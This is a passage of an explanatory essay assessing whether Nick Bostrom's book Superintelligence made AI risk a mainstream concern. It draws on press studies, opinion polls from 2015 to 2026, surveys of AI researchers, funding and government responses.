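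There is better evidence of persuasion among less famous readers. The University of Oxford reported that dozens of people had said publicly that the book changed their view of AI risk. One wrote that it made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. The university collected these remarks to support its own case. Dozens is also a small number compared with a quarter of a million copies, though most readers never post their reactions.

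The university's most convincing example is Holden Karnofsky, who ran the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Unlike Musk, he had publicly expressed doubts before the book came out and credited it afterwards. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In September 2016 he explained in a post why he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and according to the university he named *Superintelligence* as one of several reasons.

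### Other causes in the months that followed

The book soon had competition for the public's attention. On 2 December 2014 the BBC broadcast an interview with Hawking about new software that helped him communicate by predicting his next words. He also talked about more powerful machines, and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, quoted him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said that once people had developed it, it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. He and his co-authors had already credited this argument to Good in May, so he need not have got it from Bostrom.

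Tim Urban's essays are much better evidence of the book's influence. Urban wrote long, funny explanations of difficult subjects on his blog *Wait But Why*, and in January 2015 he published two about AI. The second, *The AI Revolution* (2015), came out on 27 January, the day before Gates's answer on Reddit. It opens with a quotation from Bostrom about a problem on which "quite possibly the entire future of humanity depends", and much of the rest explains Bostrom's ideas in plainer language, though Urban also recommended Barrat and Kurzweil. People who learned about AI risk from Urban therefore got some of their concern from *Superintelligence*, even if they never opened it. Bostrom's own TED talk, from March 2015, also spread his ideas to people who hadn't read the book, and it drew far more views than the book sold copies.

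The Future of Life Institute's open letter, published the same month as Urban's essays, drew less on the book. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and its signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom as well as many leading AI researchers. The letter does not mention *Superintelligence*, but the accompanying list of research priorities cites the book among many other works. Daniel Dewey, who wrote that list with Russell and Tegmark, worked at Bostrom's institute.

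The organisation behind the letter existed before the book came out, and Hawking and his co-authors had mentioned it in May 2014. Tegmark, one of its founders, described its purpose on the website Edge as getting leading AI researchers to discuss the future of their field, from lost jobs to a possible intelligence explosion. A similar letter would probably have appeared without *Superintelligence*, perhaps with a thinner section on long-term control.

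Progress in machine learning, which owed nothing to the book, may have mattered more than any of these publications. From 2012 researchers could train much larger neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and outsiders could easily appreciate the results. Machines became good at recognising images and learned to play most Atari games as well as people. This visible improvement made warnings about intelligent machines sound less far-fetched, whoever gave them. Burden and colleagues treat the book and this progress as joint causes, writing that attention from both "served as a rallying cry for research talent and funding".

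But Barrat published a similar warning only nine months before Bostrom, when the same progress was under way, and Musk recommended his book too. Nobody seems to credit Barrat with making AI risk mainstream. Luck or the timing of Musk's tweet may partly explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the one Doof Media and Goertzel both gave in 2015, that Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher who argued like one. If so, Bostrom's book mainly affected people who had heard the warning before but had not thought it respectable.

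## How attention to AI risk changed after 2014

If *Superintelligence* made AI risk mainstream, more people must have taken the risk seriously after 2014 than before. "Mainstream" could mean that newspapers covered the risk more often, that ordinary people worried about it, that AI researchers accepted it as a proper subject for research, or that governments started to act on it. There is some evidence on each, and the dates differ.

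### Press coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the most thorough study of the press. It covers everything the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million articles. Fast and Horvitz picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. For each paragraph, they paid three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how optimistic it was and mark any hopes and fears it expressed. One fear on the list was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems, which is roughly Bostrom's subject.

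The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years the study covered. But AI coverage as a whole began rising steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the book came out. Fast and Horvitz did not know why, but they noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. One article they quote on loss of control, also from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit some kinds of research.

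The fear was still rare in print. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could noticeably change a year's figure. Some of the mentions were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the concern. Throughout the period, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

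Even a sharp jump in attention in 2014 would not show that the book caused it. Hawking's article, Musk's tweet and the Future of Life Institute's open letter all came within nine months of each other, while machine learning was visibly improving, and yearly totals cannot separate their effects. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 *Times* article that sets out to explain why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. A better test of the book's influence would be to compare the number of articles that name Bostrom with the number that name only his famous readers.

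The study stops in May 2016, so it offers no comparison between the year of the book and the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Polls give a rough idea of what came later. In the Monmouth University Poll, the share of Americans who said they had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% in spring 2015 to 35% in January 2023. The question covers all AI news, most of which has nothing to do with human extinction, but the answers suggest that AI was still a minority interest in the year the book was getting most of its publicity.

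Much of the early coverage also got the book wrong. In the final version of his review in 2015, Brundage complained that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom's ideas, and of what Gates and Musk had said, were widespread in the media. Columnists tried to debunk the worry by pointing out how limited existing AI was. Bostrom had never denied this, and his case for starting safety research early did not depend on powerful AI being close. Both columns that Brundage cites as examples have Musk's name in the headline, and one appeared the day after Musk's tweet, so the columnists seem to have been arguing with Musk more than with Bostrom.

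By October 2016 the book had prominent critics. In the talk mentioned earlier, Cegłowski began with the Los Alamos physicists who calculated, before the first atomic bomb test, whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They could be confident of their answer because they understood the reactions involved. He then listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed, and gave its conclusion as "RAAAAAAR!" Some of the premises are hard to deny, such as that thinking minds exist and that brains are ordinary matter. The last, which Cegłowski called "the most unabashedly American premise", is that an AI would want to improve itself whatever its other goals.

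He clearly thought the fear was overblown, but he told his audience at a web conference in Zagreb that enough people now took it seriously for it to need an answer. His decision to prepare a 45-minute rebuttal also suggests that people had heard of the idea.

### Public opinion

Monmouth University in New Jersey twice asked adults how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The first poll, of 1,005 adults, ran from 30 March to 2 April 2015, nine months after *Superintelligence* came out in Britain and just after Gates recommended it at Boao. In that poll, 44% were very or somewhat worried and 55% were not. When the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in late January of that year, 55% were worried and 44% were not. The second poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, but chance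 would not easily explain an 11-point rise.

The two polls are almost eight years apart. ChatGPT was two months old at the time of the second poll, and 60% of respondents had already heard of products like it. People could have become more worried gradually from 2015 onwards, or suddenly that winter.

Monmouth did not ask the question before the book came out either, so its polls cannot measure a change between 2014 and 2015. But in 1987 another polling firm, Cambridge Reports, asked a more general question and found that 39% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. Monmouth found 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% to 11% and then to 9%, but most of that decline seems to have gone to the middle answer, that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. If the book and its publicity had turned the public against AI, the share expecting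 more harm should have risen further between 1987 and 2015.

The Monmouth University Poll of 2015 also shows that people who followed AI news were no more afraid of extinction than anyone else. Among those who had heard a lot about recent developments, 44% were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. This is harder to interpret because graduates were more likely to have heard a lot and much less likely to be worried. Only 28% of them were worried, against 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. The news may therefore have alarmed some people who would otherwise have been relaxed, but not enough to make the best-informed group noticeably more worried than the others.

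More recent polls have used other wordings. Since April 2023 YouGov, an online polling company, has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In September 2026, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

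| Date | Poll | Very worried or concerned | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 16% | 28% | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% | 35% | 73% |

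The last column does not show a single trend, because the pollsters worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac's wording probably produces higher figures than YouGov's, since a person can be concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival without fearing that it will end the human race. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that YouGov's question also does not make clear whether people should allow for how unlikely they think the outcome is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million might still say that the end of the human race concerns them very much.

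The samples differ as well. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of his comparison of American surveys because they can go badly wrong. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

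Monmouth and Quinnipiac are the best pair to compare, since they asked fairly similar questions and both polled random samples by telephone. Worry rose by 11 points between 2015 and January 2023, and by another 18 points in less than four years after that. The change of wording may explain some of the second rise, but probably not all of it. Much of the second rise seems to be very recent. YouGov (2025) found concern at only 37% in March 2025, lower than two years earlier, before it recovered to 43% in June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed.

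Pew Research Center (2026) has the best yearly figures, although its question is about AI in daily life and does not mention extinction. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Other surveys are less clear, and GovAI's review of this research, *What does the public think about AI?*, found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing. But the largest measured rises in concern came after ChatGPT, with perhaps another in the past year, and no poll shows one in 2014 or 2015.

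The public's main fear may differ from Bostrom's. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### AI researchers and money

AI researchers' attention to risk changed earlier than the public's. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because opinion was divided between people who saw significant risks and people who ignored the subject or thought it was science fiction. A short version of the survey came out in 2014, the same year as the book. The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050. Many experts therefore already thought such machines might arrive within their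 successors' careers, if not their own. But this survey was mainly about dates, and a later series better shows whether researchers wanted anyone to work on the risks.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied between May and June 2016. Among those who replied, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Several of the team, including Grace, worked at Bostrom's institute, though the invitation did not mention the survey's topic.

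Later surveys found higher figures. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of machine learning researchers thought AI safety deserved more priority. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and found 70%, little different from their 2022 survey. Part of the increase may be due to differences in how the surveys defined safety, but nearly all of it had happened by May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released.

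In 2016, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only to 2060, but in 2023, after ChatGPT, it moved up to 2047. Support for safety research therefore grew while researchers' expectations about the timing of advanced AI barely changed, and stopped growing when those expectations suddenly shifted.

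This survey pattern is some of the better evidence for the book's influence. If Bostrom and the people who took up his ideas gradually made the subject respectable, one would expect support to rise over several years without any change in forecasts. But the same pattern would appear if researchers had become more worried about faults in the AI systems that companies were already using. None of the surveys asked what had changed respondents' minds, and the first came two years after the book, so they do not show how researchers felt before it was published.

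In 2016 most AI researchers were not convinced by Bostrom's whole argument. Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of matching them, and the median answer was 10%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. By 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad, depending on the question's wording. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* found that experts often knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned.

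In January 2015, Brundage quoted Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, doubting Bostrom's assumption that more computing power and knowledge would produce enormously greater intelligence. Bengio thought AI research might one day hit a "wall" of complexity that also limits human brains. In May 2023 he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. He must have known of Bostrom's argument for at least eight years by then, so something else probably changed his mind.

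Funding is the one area that changed obviously within a year of publication. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. By July, according to Brundage's review, $1.5 million of this was due to go to a centre led by Bostrom. These were large sums for a field that Hawking and his co-authors had described a year earlier as four small organisations. But the money all came from Musk, who had been worried about AI before the book came out, so it is evidence of the book's influence only to the extent that the book influenced him. Brundage also mentions an interview from that April in which Bostrom said his ideas were gaining ground at big technology companies.

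### Governments

Bostrom gave a briefing at the United Nations in October 2015, fifteen months after his book appeared in Britain. The briefing suggests that some diplomats were curious, and the book may well have helped prompt the invitation. But it did not commit governments to act, and they did little about the risk of losing control of AI for several years afterwards.

Most of the change came in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries,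 including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm. Grace and colleagues write that governments in America, Britain and the European Union were only "beginning" to address AI regulation that year.

By then the book was nine years old, and ChatGPT had been out for less than a year. The book may have had an indirect effect, since Altman, who signed for OpenAI, had in 2015 called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. But politicians had ignored *Superintelligence* for nine years, so chatbots probably contributed to their interest in 2023.

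According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)*, 70% of 1,001 voters also agreed with the statement when YouGov put its exact wording to them in July 2023. Four months later, only 43% of American adults told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many people seem willing to call something a global priority without being worried about it themselves. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed agreed with the statement.

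In September 2026 Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, was still calling for mandatory US safeguards and a testing regime for AI. "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place," he said, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Voters seemed more ready than Congress to regulate AI. In that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.
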